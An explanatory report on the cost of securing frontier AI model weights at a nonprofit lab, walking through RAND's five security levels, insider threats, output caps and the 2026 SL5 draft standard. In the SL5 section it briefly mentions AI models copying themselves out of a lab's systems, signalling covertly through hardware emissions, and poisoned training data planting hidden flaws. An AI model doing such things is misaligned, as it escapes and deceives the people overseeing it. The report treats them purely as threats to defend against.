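# What it would cost a nonprofit to secure frontier AI model weights

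## Model weights, who might steal them, and the five security levels

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training produces. A large language model consists of an architecture, which is a plan for how layers of arithmetic connect, and a very long list of weights used in that arithmetic. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them over months, on thousands of processors, until the model predicts text well. The weights contain what the model has learned, so anyone with a copy of them and the machines to run them has the model.

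Companies that sell access to their best models keep the weights on their own servers, and customers send questions and receive answers through an interface. A nonprofit that trained or held a frontier-capable model, meaning one that matches or nearly matches the most capable of its time, would also need to keep its weights secret. Nobody appears to have published a figure for what that would cost. An estimate has to draw on expert benchmarks, facility designs, government cost records and past thefts, and it depends most on which attackers the nonprofit wants to stop.

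### What a thief gets

Most work on this subject builds on *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by RAND, an American nonprofit research organisation. The study draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It argues for guarding the weights ahead of everything else because they are the product of all the money a developer spends on processors, data and years of research. It cites estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models.

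A thief avoids the cost of training and needs only computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture. RAND put the cost of that computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words, a thousand of which make about 750 words). At that price, GPT-4's training bill would have bought more than 15 trillion tokens of output. The architecture is a much smaller secret than the weights. Many engineers know it from memory, and a thief might work it out from the structure of the weights.

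Frontier companies rarely disclose how big their weight files are, but the size of a recent open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download) is public. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K3 in July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights), and the download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), or about 4.5 bits per parameter. At 8 bits per parameter, it would be 2.8 terabytes. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that K3 finished just behind GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 on many benchmarks, so its size is a fair guide to the size of a near-frontier model.

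A file like that fits on a portable drive, but RAND counts its size in the defender's favour because a transfer of terabytes over a network is easier to notice and block than the leak of a document. Running the model takes powerful hardware, but that hardware is for sale. The model page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists a commercial Dell server with Nvidia B300 processors as compatible. *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3* (Leung, 2026) reports that K3 uses only about 50 billion of its parameters for each token, so it needs less computation than the file size suggests.

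A company can change a stolen password, but it can't change a stolen copy of its model's weights. Some of its protections against misuse are outside the model, in filters and in staff who watch for suspicious customers, so the thief leaves them behind. The rest come from training the model to refuse certain requests. The stolen copy keeps those refusals, but ordinary fine-tuning can remove them. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) lists fine-tuning among the things that anyone may now do with K3.

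The law is at best a partial remedy once weights are stolen. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, points out that large or heavily used models are more likely to depend on commercial data centres, which affects how well take-down requests work. A criminal who rents servers might lose them after such a request, but a state with its own data centres would not, and both would still have a copy of the weights.

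### Five classes of attacker, five levels of defence

RAND sorts attackers by "operational capacity", from OC1 to OC5, and defines a security level for each class by the attacks that level should withstand. SL3, for example, is the security needed to stop OC3 attackers. The table condenses the definitions. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reprints them.

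| Level | What the system can do | Matching attacker | Size of one operation | What the attacker starts with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Likely stop amateur attempts | OC1: hobbyists, and better hackers firing at random | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access |
| SL2 | Likely stop most opportunistic professional attacks | OC2: individual professional hackers, and capable groups on low-priority work | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Personal hacking tools, no access |
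| SL3 | Likely stop crime syndicates or insiders | OC3: major criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far fewer resources | Major attack infrastructure but no access; the insider has significant access |
| SL4 | Likely stop most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | OC4: many leading state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies | 100 people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications |
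| SL5 | Plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | OC5: the handful of operations that the strongest states care about most | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

SL3 is the first level designed to cover insiders. RAND leaves them out of its threat model for SL2, but warns that they are among the biggest risks a system at that level faces. At SL3, RAND puts a single resentful researcher in the same class as ten professional criminals with a million dollars because, it says, a robust defence against either takes a comparable investment, even though the measures overlap only in part. Theft by an insider is easier when researchers keep weights on their laptops, which a speaker in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, said still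 sometimes happens at AI labs.

The insider at OC3 has few resources. An employee whom an intelligence service has planted, bribed or blackmailed also has the service's resources. On RAND's definitions, that employee looks more like part of an OC4 or OC5 operation, which has specialists in recruiting human sources. A lab at SL3 should not assume it can stop such an employee. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a nonprofit task force of security engineers, adds AI models that try to copy themselves out of a lab's systems as a distinct form of insider threat, but has no measures aimed specifically at them.

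State attackers first appear at SL4, where the frequency of attacks matters as much as their size. By RAND's definition, the top cyber-capable countries can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, so even a laboratory that isn't especially important may become a target, possibly more than once. If, for illustration, a system had a 95 percent chance of stopping each OC4 operation, ten independent attempts would have about a 40 percent chance of at least one success.

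The budgets in the table also make defence look easier than it is. They cover one operation, but a state that has already paid for its tools and its stock of unreported software flaws can reuse them on the next target at little extra cost. For this reason, RAND warns against judging a system's security by what it would cost to develop an attack on it from scratch. Spending $10 million on defence does not by itself make a nonprofit's security equal to a $10 million OC4 operation.

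Whether a nonprofit could become one of the few OC5 targets depends on what its model can do. The Cipher Brief's opinion column *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* names military use, hacking of infrastructure and faster AI research as China's likely uses for stolen American models. Thiergart and colleagues expect faster AI research to matter most. Their main case for SL5 is a laboratory close to automating AI research, where a model is more valuable for internal work than for serving customers. If that is right, not selling its model does little to protect a lab from theft.

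SL5 is also the only level RAND defines without the word "likely". In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable. Sella Nevo, who led that study, later wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier systems and defend them against the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. The task force behind the draft standard wants companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

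All five levels concern weights. The methods behind a model are a separate secret and are harder to protect, because people remember them and talk about them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use a separate scale for methods, and consider it reasonable for an organisation to secure its weights at level 4 and its methods at level 2. "SL" on its own here always refers to weights.

### Four positions a nonprofit can be in

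A nonprofit that wants to work with frontier AI can be in one of four positions, and it may not have any weights that could be stolen.

- (a) It works on a company's model through an interface and holds nothing. The company guards the weights and can watch how people use the model. The nonprofit gives up some kinds of research in exchange. Thiergart and colleagues list mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model, among the tasks that need direct access to the weights. They list fine-tuning too, although companies can offer customers a form of that through the interface.
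- (b) It runs open-weight models on its own or rented machines. RAND sees no value in securing a particular copy of a model that the public can already download. Since K3 this has been a way to work on something close to the frontier with no weight-security bill at all. One exception seems to follow from RAND's reasoning: if the nonprofit trains an open model further and gives it a dangerous new ability, the altered weights are not public, and they may need guarding.
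- (c) It holds a copy of a company's closed weights. RAND calls this arrangement on-premises deployment. A thief will go for the least protected copy, so a nonprofit with weaker security than the company's lowers the security of the model as a whole. The company would have good reason to insist on its own standard or a stricter one.
- (d) It trains its own frontier-capable model. It then has to protect the training run and the research systems around it as well as the finished file, and no company stands behind it to set the standard or share the expense.

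The cost question arises for (c) and (d). For (a) and (b), the ordinary good practice that any organisation with passwords and private data needs anyway is enough.

### The example lab

To make the costs concrete, this report uses an example lab, an invented nonprofit in position (d). The lab has 200 staff and no outside customers, and it spends $500 million a year on computing. It holds a single model with a trillion parameters, a round number on the small side and a little over a third of K3's count. At 8 bits per parameter, the model is a 1-terabyte file. If nothing blocked the transfer, an office connection of one gigabit per second could send the file out in about two and a quarter hours.

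The lab has more money than most of the attackers in the table, but less than a few of them. An OC4 operation's entire budget is $10 million, about what the lab spends on computing in a week. An OC5 operation could spend as much as the lab spends on computing in two years.

A nonprofit lab has no sales revenue to pay for security. A company can recover the cost of guards and locked-down hardware from its customers, but the lab has to cover it with gifts and grants, which are limited. The lab also lacks the usual commercial motive to protect its weights. Nevo argues that companies underinvest in security partly because most of the harm from a compromised system falls on other people, and partly because a company that spends heavily on security loses ground to competitors. The competitive pressure is probably weaker for a nonprofit, but the problem of harm falling on others is if anything worse,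 since a theft would cost the lab no revenue. Its reason to pay has to come from its mission, and from donors who accept that a large share of their money will go toward preventing a theft they may never see.

The example lab, however, can disconnect its model from the internet because no customer needs it online. RAND's analysis assumes that frontier models must be constantly available over the internet, and notes that this limits how far a company can isolate them. RAND also judged in 2024 that off-the-shelf products and standard practice could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. For SL5, Thiergart and colleagues propose a network with no outside connections that serves training, research and internal use, which is roughly all the example lab does.

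How much this saves depends on the research. RAND notes that most uses of a model do not require free access to the full weights, so people can work through a narrow interface instead. That works for customers asking questions, but less well for a lab whose staff want to study the model's internals or retrain it, because each researcher with that kind of access is one more person who could take a copy.

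## What security experts say each level requires

An appendix to RAND's 2024 study is the closest thing to a specification for the example lab. It describes a benchmark system for each security level, down to how many people may have access to the weights and how many gigabytes may leave the building in a month. It doesn't price any of the controls, but some come with headcounts, quotas or delays that a budget can start from.

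### How the benchmarks came about

The study drew on 32 interviews according to its methods chapter, but 31 according to its conclusion. Fourteen interviewees worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. Four more were independent AI experts who had worked at frontier organisations. Six were government specialists in information security, and six came from the security industry. Only two specialised in insider threats.

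RAND drew on the interviews and published cases to list 38 attack routes in nine categories, ranging from unpatched software to bribery, tampered hardware and a military takeover of the data centre. It included a route if there was evidence that it had worked in the real world, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several of them knew of cases that had never become public.

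The experts then estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed by each route in a single operation. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20 percent, each further point adds 20 percentage points, and 5 means more than 80 percent. The estimates assume that the target is an average technology company with SL1 protection. An attack succeeds if it directly helps the attacker get closer to the weights, so the scores don't measure the chance of a completed theft. Most experts scored fewer than half of the routes, and they revised the scores over several rounds and in workshops. Each final score only roughly represents the middle of their opinions, because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of single figures.

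RAND first used the scores to place each defence against an attack route in the lowest level whose matching attacker scores above 1 for that route. For example, placing a trained agent among a company's job applicants scores 1 for OC3 attackers and 3 for OC4, so by this rule defences against it start at SL4. RAND then adjusted the lists with the experts to account for factors that no single score captures, such as the need for a second defence in case the first fails.

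All of this is structured opinion. The method did not include testing a benchmark system against real or simulated attackers. The scores also describe attacks on a weakly defended company, so they show how dangerous each route is before anyone spends money defending against it. They don't show how much any control reduces the danger, which a lab would need to know to rank controls by value for money. The scores date from 2024, and Nevo has since warned that AI models will increasingly strengthen attackers with few resources. If so, the scores for the lower classes of attacker may already be too low.

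### SL3: controls on people who already have access

SL1 and SL2 are mostly ordinary good practice, such as updating software promptly and keeping the weights on servers rather than laptops. At SL3, security starts to change how researchers work. The weights stay in a few centrally managed places, and researchers can't make extra copies for convenience. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve each copy of the full weights.

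RAND caps the number of people with each type of access. Up to 100 may run their own code on the weights through an interface that limits output, up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies. The caps don't change with the size of the organisation, so the first would hardly restrict access at the example lab, where 100 people are half the staff.

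Authorised people also have to work through an interface that makes copying difficult. The study offers three designs:

- (a) The interface offers only functions that the security team has approved. Ordinary users send text and get text back. Researchers who train the model can run data through it and get the final layer's results, or send in gradients (the corrections that training uses) and get back the gradients for the inputs. Approval has to be strict. A function that reads one weight looks harmless, but at the example lab somebody could call it a trillion times and have the model.
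- (b) Researchers run any code they like on a machine with a cap on its total output, for example 1 percent of the size of the weights per year.
- (c) Researchers do whatever they like with the weights inside a room that has no outside connections, and no storage device goes in or out. This suits the most flexible work, but it costs more and is harder to extend to many people.

Many existing workflows, including popular debugging and interpretability tools, fit none of these because they give the user full access to the weights. For a lab that studies its model's internals, rebuilding those tools is probably one of the largest costs of SL3. That cost would be engineers' time and might never appear in the security budget.

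One sample limit for design (b), 400 kilobytes an hour, allows about 3.5 gigabytes a year, well under 1 percent of the example lab's 1-terabyte file. Another gives each approved researcher 1 gigabyte a month, with a limit of perhaps 50 accounts, for a total of 600 gigabytes a year. RAND advises assuming that a thief would settle for a copy compressed to 4 bits per weight, which for the lab is 500 gigabytes. One researcher on that quota would need more than 40 years to remove it, but someone who controlled all 50 accounts and went unnoticed would need ten months. RAND also recommends treating the useful size of the weights as at least ten times smaller than the actual file, since part of a model might be dangerous on its own. On that assumption, the 50 accounts would need two months. The personal quota therefore protects against a lone insider, but the lab would also need a separate, much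 lower cap on the total across all accounts.

At least two people must approve any change to sensitive code, and the system must not let anyone bypass this. Security staff must review other sensitive actions before they go ahead, which may cause significant delay. The example lab spends about $1.4 million a day on computing, so hiring a few more reviewers would cost less than letting a slow review leave the processors idle for even one day.

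At SL3, every employee gets a background check, and people with access to the weights or to sensitive systems go through extensive screening every six months. Staff also learn how to recognise and report a suspicious approach. There is some evidence that this is useful. According to a US Department of Defense report cited by RAND, in almost 40 percent of cases where employees were convicted of taking material out, other people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest.

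The lab would also hire an elite outside red team, a group paid to attack its systems and report what worked. The team gets substantial funding, the system's design and code, and employee credentials so that it can imitate an insider. The lab's own security team should have a capacity of at least two dozen people or 5 percent of headcount, whichever is larger. A lab with 200 staff would therefore need two dozen, or roughly one security specialist for every eight employees. The 5 percent rule applies only above about 480 staff, so below that size, smaller organisations pay more per employee.

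### SL4: limits built into hardware, and a team of 100

At SL4, RAND no longer relies on software or general-purpose hardware at the points where security matters most. The limit on outgoing data becomes physical, such as a low-bandwidth cable, and covers every continuous connection out of the weight enclave (the isolated part of the data centre that holds the weights). RAND suggests capping outgoing data at 5 percent of the size of the weights per year. For the example lab, that's 50 gigabytes a year, or about 13 kilobits per second on average, slower than an old dial-up modem.

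That is still plenty for text. Split among 200 people, it gives each about 250 megabytes a year, or roughly 60 million tokens. Recordings of the model's internal activity would use up the allowance far faster, so the lab would have to analyse them inside the enclave and send out only the results.

The software that researchers use is a bigger problem. SL4 allows only reviewed applications on any device with access, and RAND expects popular machine-learning platforms to fail a strict review because they depend on so much outside code. Securing or replacing them would take a very significant effort. The code inside the hardware also needs an audit, and RAND identifies graphics processors and network cards as particularly large gaps. A nonprofit could not close those gaps without the manufacturers' help.

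Other SL4 controls add delay and inconvenience. Changes to the code that handles the weights must wait at least 24 hours, so that nobody can propose and approve one overnight from a colleague's machine. Phones must stay outside. Even two people together need someone else's approval to reach the machines. A standard cloud service probably can't meet these requirements, but a specialised one might. Where available, SL4 also includes confidential computing, which uses hardware to isolate data during processing.

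The insider-threat programme has two tiers at this level. Everyone with access to internal systems comes under a programme like the one the US government requires for people who handle classified information. People with direct access to the weights come under one comparable to the Pentagon's reliability programme for staff who work with nuclear weapons, which involves some monitoring and, if possible, support from counterintelligence agencies. Employees also undergo occasional integrity tests. RAND says it is unclear how well such tests predict behaviour, but that at least some forms deter misconduct.

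SL4 extends vetting to investors and anyone else with influence over the organisation. A nonprofit has donors instead of investors, and the study's list of attack routes includes grants that look innocent at first but later give the donor leverage to demand access. The example lab would need to find out where its large gifts come from and turn some of them down, which would add lost income to the cost of security.

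The security team grows to about 100 people, half as many as the example lab's entire staff. At least ten should have hands-on experience with state-level attackers, and some should be able to discover serious unreported software flaws. The team also has a veto over decisions about networks, products and the workplace. The study gives no price for SL4, describing information security spending only as a "nonnegligible portion" of the organisation's annual budget.

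### SL5: an isolated network and nobody alone

SL5 requires training, and research that needs direct access to the weights, to take place on a network with no outside connections. Exports from that network are rare, need approval from several people, and may total no more than 50 gigabytes a month by any means, including discs and paper. The cap is the same for smaller models. It allows the example lab to export 600 gigabytes a year, which is more than a complete 4-bit copy of its model, so most of the protection comes from the people who review each export. The lab would do better to set its own lower cap.

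For everyday use of a model, RAND proposed a sealed device that would hold and run the weights but be physically unable to output them. RAND knew of no such device in 2024. The example lab might not need one if it ran everything inside the isolated network. Its researchers would then have to use the model on site, which would make it harder to hire people who live elsewhere.

At SL5, nobody works on the system alone, even with full authorisation. This rule would double the staff hours inside if each researcher needed a minder, but two researchers working together would satisfy it more cheaply. Armed guards are on duty at all times, and staff inspect every device on the network about once a week for drill holes, swapped cables and hidden electronics. If the system breaks down, nobody may plug in an outside device to find the fault, so outages last longer and the processors may be idle.

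Senior officials and everyone who handles sensitive material also receive personal protection, which can include security guards and counterintelligence support. Each person added to the access list raises the cost, so a short list, which is mainly a security measure at the lower levels, also saves a lot of money at SL5.

The study concluded in 2024 that SL5 was out of reach and that achieving all of it would probably require assistance from the national security community. This is because SL5 calls for software and hardware that very reliable sources have developed or recommended, and that community is the study's main example of such a source. A nonprofit can't buy such software and hardware on the open market. The obstacle in 2024 was development work more than science, since RAND had left out any measure that needed novel research.

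That verdict has partly changed. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that an SL5 facility for running finished models is possible today with proven technology, if its users accept fixed software, limited connectivity and restricted physical access. Fixed software and limited connectivity would make work difficult for a lab that trains and modifies models. Thiergart and colleagues aim their draft standard at training and modifying models as well as running them.

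### Why two layers become four and then eight

RAND requires two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A layer counts as independent if the organisation believes it would hold even after every other layer failed. Testers attack each layer separately, and if any layer fails, the whole system fails the test.

Requirements increase because stronger attackers have more zero-days, software flaws that the vendor doesn't yet know about and so hasn't fixed. Each sells for $10,000 to $2.5 million, and an earlier RAND study estimated that the median time before an outsider discovers one is five years. A criminal group may have one or two, while a state may have dozens, and the strongest states can produce new ones quickly. Two layers of defense might stop an attacker with one zero-day, but an attacker with 50 can probably find one that works on each layer.

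Some invented numbers illustrate the doubling. If an attacker can break any given layer 30 percent of the time, two independent layers let that attacker through 9 percent of the time. If a stronger attacker can break each layer 55 percent of the time, it takes four layers to get back to about 9 percent, and at 74 percent it takes eight. The study's argument is based on the supply of zero-days, not on a calculation like this, so two, four and eight are better read as a rule of thumb.

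The arithmetic works only if the layers are independent, and the cost comes from making them independent. Eight products from one vendor may share a flaw, and eight encrypted stores are one layer if the same administrator holds all the keys. Experts told RAND that, even in well-defended systems, someone in operations or the legal department may have emergency access to everything. SL5 therefore bans backup ways to recover a key, so a lab that loses a key permanently loses the data.

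### Why insiders are expensive to stop

Locks and firewalls are meant to keep outsiders out, so they take little of the staff's time. Controls against insiders, such as narrow interfaces, approvals and supervised rooms, burden every researcher every day, even though almost all of them are honest. These controls also stop an outsider who has taken over an employee's account.

The study's scores for routes that go through people show how the threat grows. OC1 and OC2 attackers score 1 on all five.

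| Route | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribes and cooperation | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Extortion | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Placing a trained candidate in a job | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Leverage over the organisation, for example through grants | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Access that the organisation's own leaders approve | 2 | 3 | 5 |

By these estimates, one well-run criminal operation has a 60 to 80 percent chance of bribing an employee of an average technology company into giving useful help. But the experts' opinions on this kind of attack varied widely, and few of the interviewees specialised in it.

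RAND says the scores are high because recruiting someone is easier than most people imagine. Recruiters can hide who they work for and what they want, and invent a story to suit the employee's beliefs. They might talk about openness to an employee who thinks the organisation should be more open, or about a plan to slow AI progress to one who thinks it is too fast. A nonprofit lab might be more exposed than a company, because many of its staff chose the job out of conviction and talk openly about what they believe. Bribes may work less well on them, but that would not help much if the recruiter can appeal to the mission instead.

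Threats take even fewer resources. A petty criminal can find out where somebody lives. An intelligence service can persuade an employee to copy one unimportant file, then explain how serious that was and threaten to report it. Planting a job candidate is harder, but the same candidate can apply to many organisations because they hire on similar criteria. A state can therefore train an agent long before it picks a target.

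A large share of insider risk involves no malice. In the breach of the password company LastPass, the attackers got in through a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer. A fix had been available for more than two years.

That case also shows why strength against one route doesn't make up for weakness in another. If the example lab pays for armed guards and hardware limits while one researcher keeps a forgotten copy on an ordinary server, the thief will target the server. Attacks on less secure copies score 5 for both classes of state attacker. Meeting half of the SL4 controls therefore doesn't put a lab halfway between SL3 and SL4. RAND generally recommends completing one level before spending on the next, but an organisation with only a few years to climb several levels should start early on whatever takes longest to build.

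The controls at a level therefore need to be funded together. A donor who pays for the vault but not the staff screening may add very little security.

### Where the experts disagreed

The interviewees largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, and differed over details at SL3. They disagreed much more deeply about SL4 and SL5, which account for nearly all the cost. Some thought the SL3 benchmark was enough to protect against every attacker. Others claimed that no system could be a serious obstacle to an OC5 operation.

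If the first group is right, the example lab can stop at a team of two dozen. That position is hard to reconcile with the scores for planted candidates and for leverage over the organisation, which are negligible at OC3 and high at OC5, although those scores come from the same kind of opinion. The second group may well be right about the most capable operations, but its argument hardly applies to SL4. OC4 operations are far more frequent than OC5 ones, so most of what a lab gains by going beyond SL3 is protection against OC4. SL4 is therefore probably worth having, whichever group is right about SL5.

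The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, and others considered this unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. RAND suggests that narrower interfaces to the weights can resolve much of this conflict. At the example lab, 30 people would be 15 percent of the staff, and the lab might have to choose its research to fit the access rule.

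Experts disagreed just as much about output limits. Supporters called them incredibly useful and said that legitimate users would barely notice them, while critics called them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. The harm is probably smallest for a lab with no customers, because the text its own staff need fits easily under the cap. The charge of ineffectiveness is harder to dismiss, because the approach relies on the weights being large, and RAND accepts that it may fail if much smaller models become dangerous.

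The experts agreed more on which controls belong at each level than on which ones matter most, and the controls that reduce productivity and collaboration the most were the most controversial. So the study gives a lab with only 60 percent of the necessary money no good guide to which controls to buy. It does report overwhelming agreement on the importance of sound basic infrastructure, because the other controls depend on it, and on confidential computing as the most promising next step.

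### The SL3 standard of 2026

RAND said in 2024 that its benchmarks were not a standard, but there is now a standard for SL3. Jair Aguirre presented it on 22 July 2026 at an online workshop run by NIST, the US government's standards agency. The workshop was part of NIST's effort to develop standards for secure AI data centres. RAND published *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) on 25 August.

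The standard's 262 controls, adapted from NIST's general catalogue of security controls (Special Publication 800-53), address 31 attack routes that the researchers rate as highly feasible. SL3 is still aimed at organised criminals and insiders rather than states, but the standard makes it easier to check. The 2024 benchmark left much to each security team's judgement, so a lab could argue at length about whether it had met the benchmark. An auditor can work through a numbered list, and a company that lends its weights to a nonprofit could write the list into the contract.

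RAND also says an organisation can put the controls in place step by step within six to 12 months. Its announcement of the standard doesn't include a cost, but the labour can be roughly estimated from the timescale. If the example lab hired two dozen security staff, as in the 2024 benchmark, and they worked on nothing else, the job would take 12 to 24 person-years. That excludes equipment, the outside red team and the time researchers would spend rebuilding their tools.

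SL4 has had less attention. The NIST agenda lists a talk by Lisa Thiergart on SL5 and one by Aguirre on SL3, but no title mentions SL4. A lab aiming for SL4 may still have to work from the 2024 appendix and from government rules written for other kinds of secrets.

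## Published designs for facilities meant to resist a state

Two designs for SL5 came out in 2026, though SL4 may lack a current standard. The draft SL5 Standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, is for a laboratory that trains, alters and studies its own models. RAND designed a data centre that only runs a finished model. Neither the draft standard nor RAND's summary of its design gives a price, but both show what a lab would have to build and how its researchers would have to work.

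### The SL5 Standard

The task force behind the standard is a project inside a 501(c)(3), the US tax category for charities, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. About 100 specialists from frontier labs, government and data-centre companies worked on the technical side. The draft's acknowledgements name senior security staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, with a note that being listed doesn't imply endorsement. Like RAND's benchmarks, the standard is expert opinion, but some practical evidence may follow. The research programme MATS reports that the team is now prototyping mock SL5 data centres with frontier labs.

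The standard is a set of additions to SP 800-53, the NIST catalogue that RAND adapted for SL3. Under each control, the draft reprints NIST's text and adds what SL5 requires. It covers a little over 40 controls, compared with RAND's 262, because this first version includes only what a lab must plan years ahead. Thiergart and colleagues say that SL5 also needs most of the controls in existing high-security baselines, including the Pentagon's rules for cloud services that hold secret data. A budget based on the draft alone would therefore be too low.

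Labs are meant to prepare early so that they can implement SL5 within six months of deciding to. A nonprofit could pay now for the parts that take years, and for the rest only if its model turned out to be worth a state's best effort to steal it. But the slow parts are buildings and chips, which are probably also the expensive ones.

The design places the weights inside several boundaries:

| Area | What is there | What may run or cross the boundary |
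|---|---|---|
| Black Zone | Rooms and systems with no network path to protected information | Nothing connects to the SL5 Network |
| Staging area | Outside data waiting for screening | Data moves inward only after it passes |
| SL5 Network, inside Red Zones | Research systems, less dangerous models, experiments that AI models write and run | Code without a full human review may run in confined environments; no link to any outside network |
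| Weight enclave, inside the SL5 Network | The protected models and every machine that trains, runs, alters or examines them | Only tested and signed code runs; hardware caps the outgoing data |

The SL5 Network can extend over several sites, including offices in a city such as San Francisco, but a weight enclave must stay in one facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. Any transfer over the output cap travels on encrypted disks. These restrictions are a serious problem for a company that trains one model across several data centres. The draft's only workaround, which is speculative, is for the sites to exchange training updates once a day on physical media. The example lab avoids the problem if all its processors are in one building.

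The cap on outgoing data, or egress limit, is a last defence in case a thief gets past all the others unnoticed. The draft leaves each lab to derive its own limit from the size of its model. A lab can reduce the data it sends out by, for example, discarding a model's intermediate reasoning and exporting only the answer.

#### The building

Red Zones follow the rules for a SCIF, or sensitive compartmented information facility, a room or building where US officials handle the most secret material. Walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken shell that muffles speech. Red Zones have no windows unless safety codes require them. Shielding keeps radio signals in, and separate power equipment stops an eavesdropper from inferring the machines' activity from the power line. Every entrance has two sets of interlocking doors so that nobody can follow a colleague in. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones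 stay outside. Somebody must respond to an alarm within five minutes if protected material is in the open, or within 15 if it is locked in approved containers.

The draft is stricter about cables than the SCIF rules. Even encrypted traffic from a weight enclave must run through hardened, alarmed conduit when it leaves the Red Zone. The racks in an enclave also need their own 100 decibels of shielding, which cuts the power of a leaking signal by a factor of ten billion. Thiergart and colleagues also recommend this shielding because an advanced model might learn to send messages by varying the emissions of its own hardware.

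Several decisions that would affect the construction cost are still open. The draft applies only some of the SCIF rules, and fewer for a lab that fears only theft of its weights and keys than for one that also fears sabotage or the loss of its methods. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building, or whether the racks need the full 100 decibels. They let the lab's chief security officer certify the facility, since a private lab has no government accreditor, but ask whether this gives meaningful assurance. Self-certification would be cheaper, though a donor might reasonably want an outside inspector.

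#### The processors

A host computer controls an ordinary AI processor, and somebody who controls the host can often read the processor's memory. The standard calls for processors that protect the model from the host. The host passes encrypted data to the processor, which blocks the host's access to the relevant memory before decrypting the data. The processor then computes, encrypts the result and only then restores the host's access. The manufacturer builds a key into each chip, which makes it possible to verify the chip's identity and the firmware it is running. Traffic between chips is also encrypted, and the chips need protection against being opened.

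Current products fall short of this. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell processors depend on a protected part of the host's processor to isolate memory and check code, and that commercial suppliers exclude physical attacks from the threats they design against.

Signed code doesn't solve the whole problem either, because a thief may be able to copy the weights by combining permitted operations that each look harmless. One possible defence is firmware that accepts operations only in an approved order, which a research design called Ascend-CC demonstrated in 2024. A lab could instead allow only fused kernels, which are bundles of operations compiled into a single unit, after checking that no bundle or combination of bundles leaks data. Using fused kernels doesn't require the chipmaker's cooperation, but it gives the lab's engineers more work.

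Chipmakers have to design security features into a processor years before anyone can buy it. The example lab's computing budget is large for a charity but probably too small to change a chipmaker's plans, so the lab would have to wait for features that larger buyers had asked for.

#### The people

The draft replaces government clearances with five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5. Everyone completes a "Private SF-86", modelled on the US security clearance form, and the employer checks it against sources a private organisation may lawfully use. At the top two levels, staff and the people who vouch for them also sit for interviews. Obligations grow with the level. SenL-3 staff report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, SenL-4 staff give notice of travel, and SenL-5 staff accept restrictions that continue after they leave.

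SenL-5 is meant for the custodians of the weights, but the building rules would extend it much further. Every terminal on the SL5 Network is in a Red Zone. Under the March 2026 draft, two authorised people must be present in a Red Zone at all times, and anyone without SenL-5 must be escorted throughout by someone who has it. Suppose 60 of the example lab's 200 staff use the network every day. The lab would have to vet all 60 to SenL-5 or pay for escorts. Vetting all 60 would mean about 55 rescreenings a year, at one per person every 13 months.

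Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting inherently limited and think labs may need a classified contract, shared government information or new legal powers. They also doubt whether the monitoring is feasible under privacy laws in California and Illinois, and have not settled on a standard for screening people who aren't US citizens. A California nonprofit with many foreign researchers would face both problems.

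#### The supply chain

The lab has to inspect critical hardware for tampering before use and at intervals afterwards, using methods that include X-rays and electrical tests. It must also test a sample of its AI processors to confirm that the security features work, and extend its requirements to its suppliers' subcontractors. Private companies can use the Trusted Foundry programme, which certifies chip suppliers for defence work, only if they have a government contract.

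The draft treats training data as another supply that an enemy can contaminate, by planting text that gives the model a hidden flaw or code that misleads an AI reviewer. All outside data therefore waits in the staging area for automated screening, and people review what the screening flags. If, for example, the lab brought in 10 terabytes of text and the screening flagged one part in ten thousand, reviewers would have a gigabyte to read, or roughly 170 million words. One person reading 250 words a minute would need about six working years. The draft lets labs review a sample instead.

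Thiergart and colleagues accept that no existing detector is good enough against a sophisticated attacker, and they require labs to invest in research on better ones. For a nonprofit this is an open-ended expense, because nobody knows whether the research will succeed.

### RAND's data centre for finished models

RAND's secure inference data centre is only for inference, which means running a trained model to get answers from it. Its designers can therefore leave out most of what makes an ordinary data centre hard to defend.

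The design has strict partitions, and data moves between some of them through data diodes, which are links that can physically carry signals in only one direction. One example is an optical fibre with a light source at one end and only a sensor at the other. Ordinary network attacks depend on sending something to a machine, seeing how it responds and adjusting, but no response can return through a diode. The facility still has to send out answers, so it needs an outbound route, and the defenders can concentrate their checks there.

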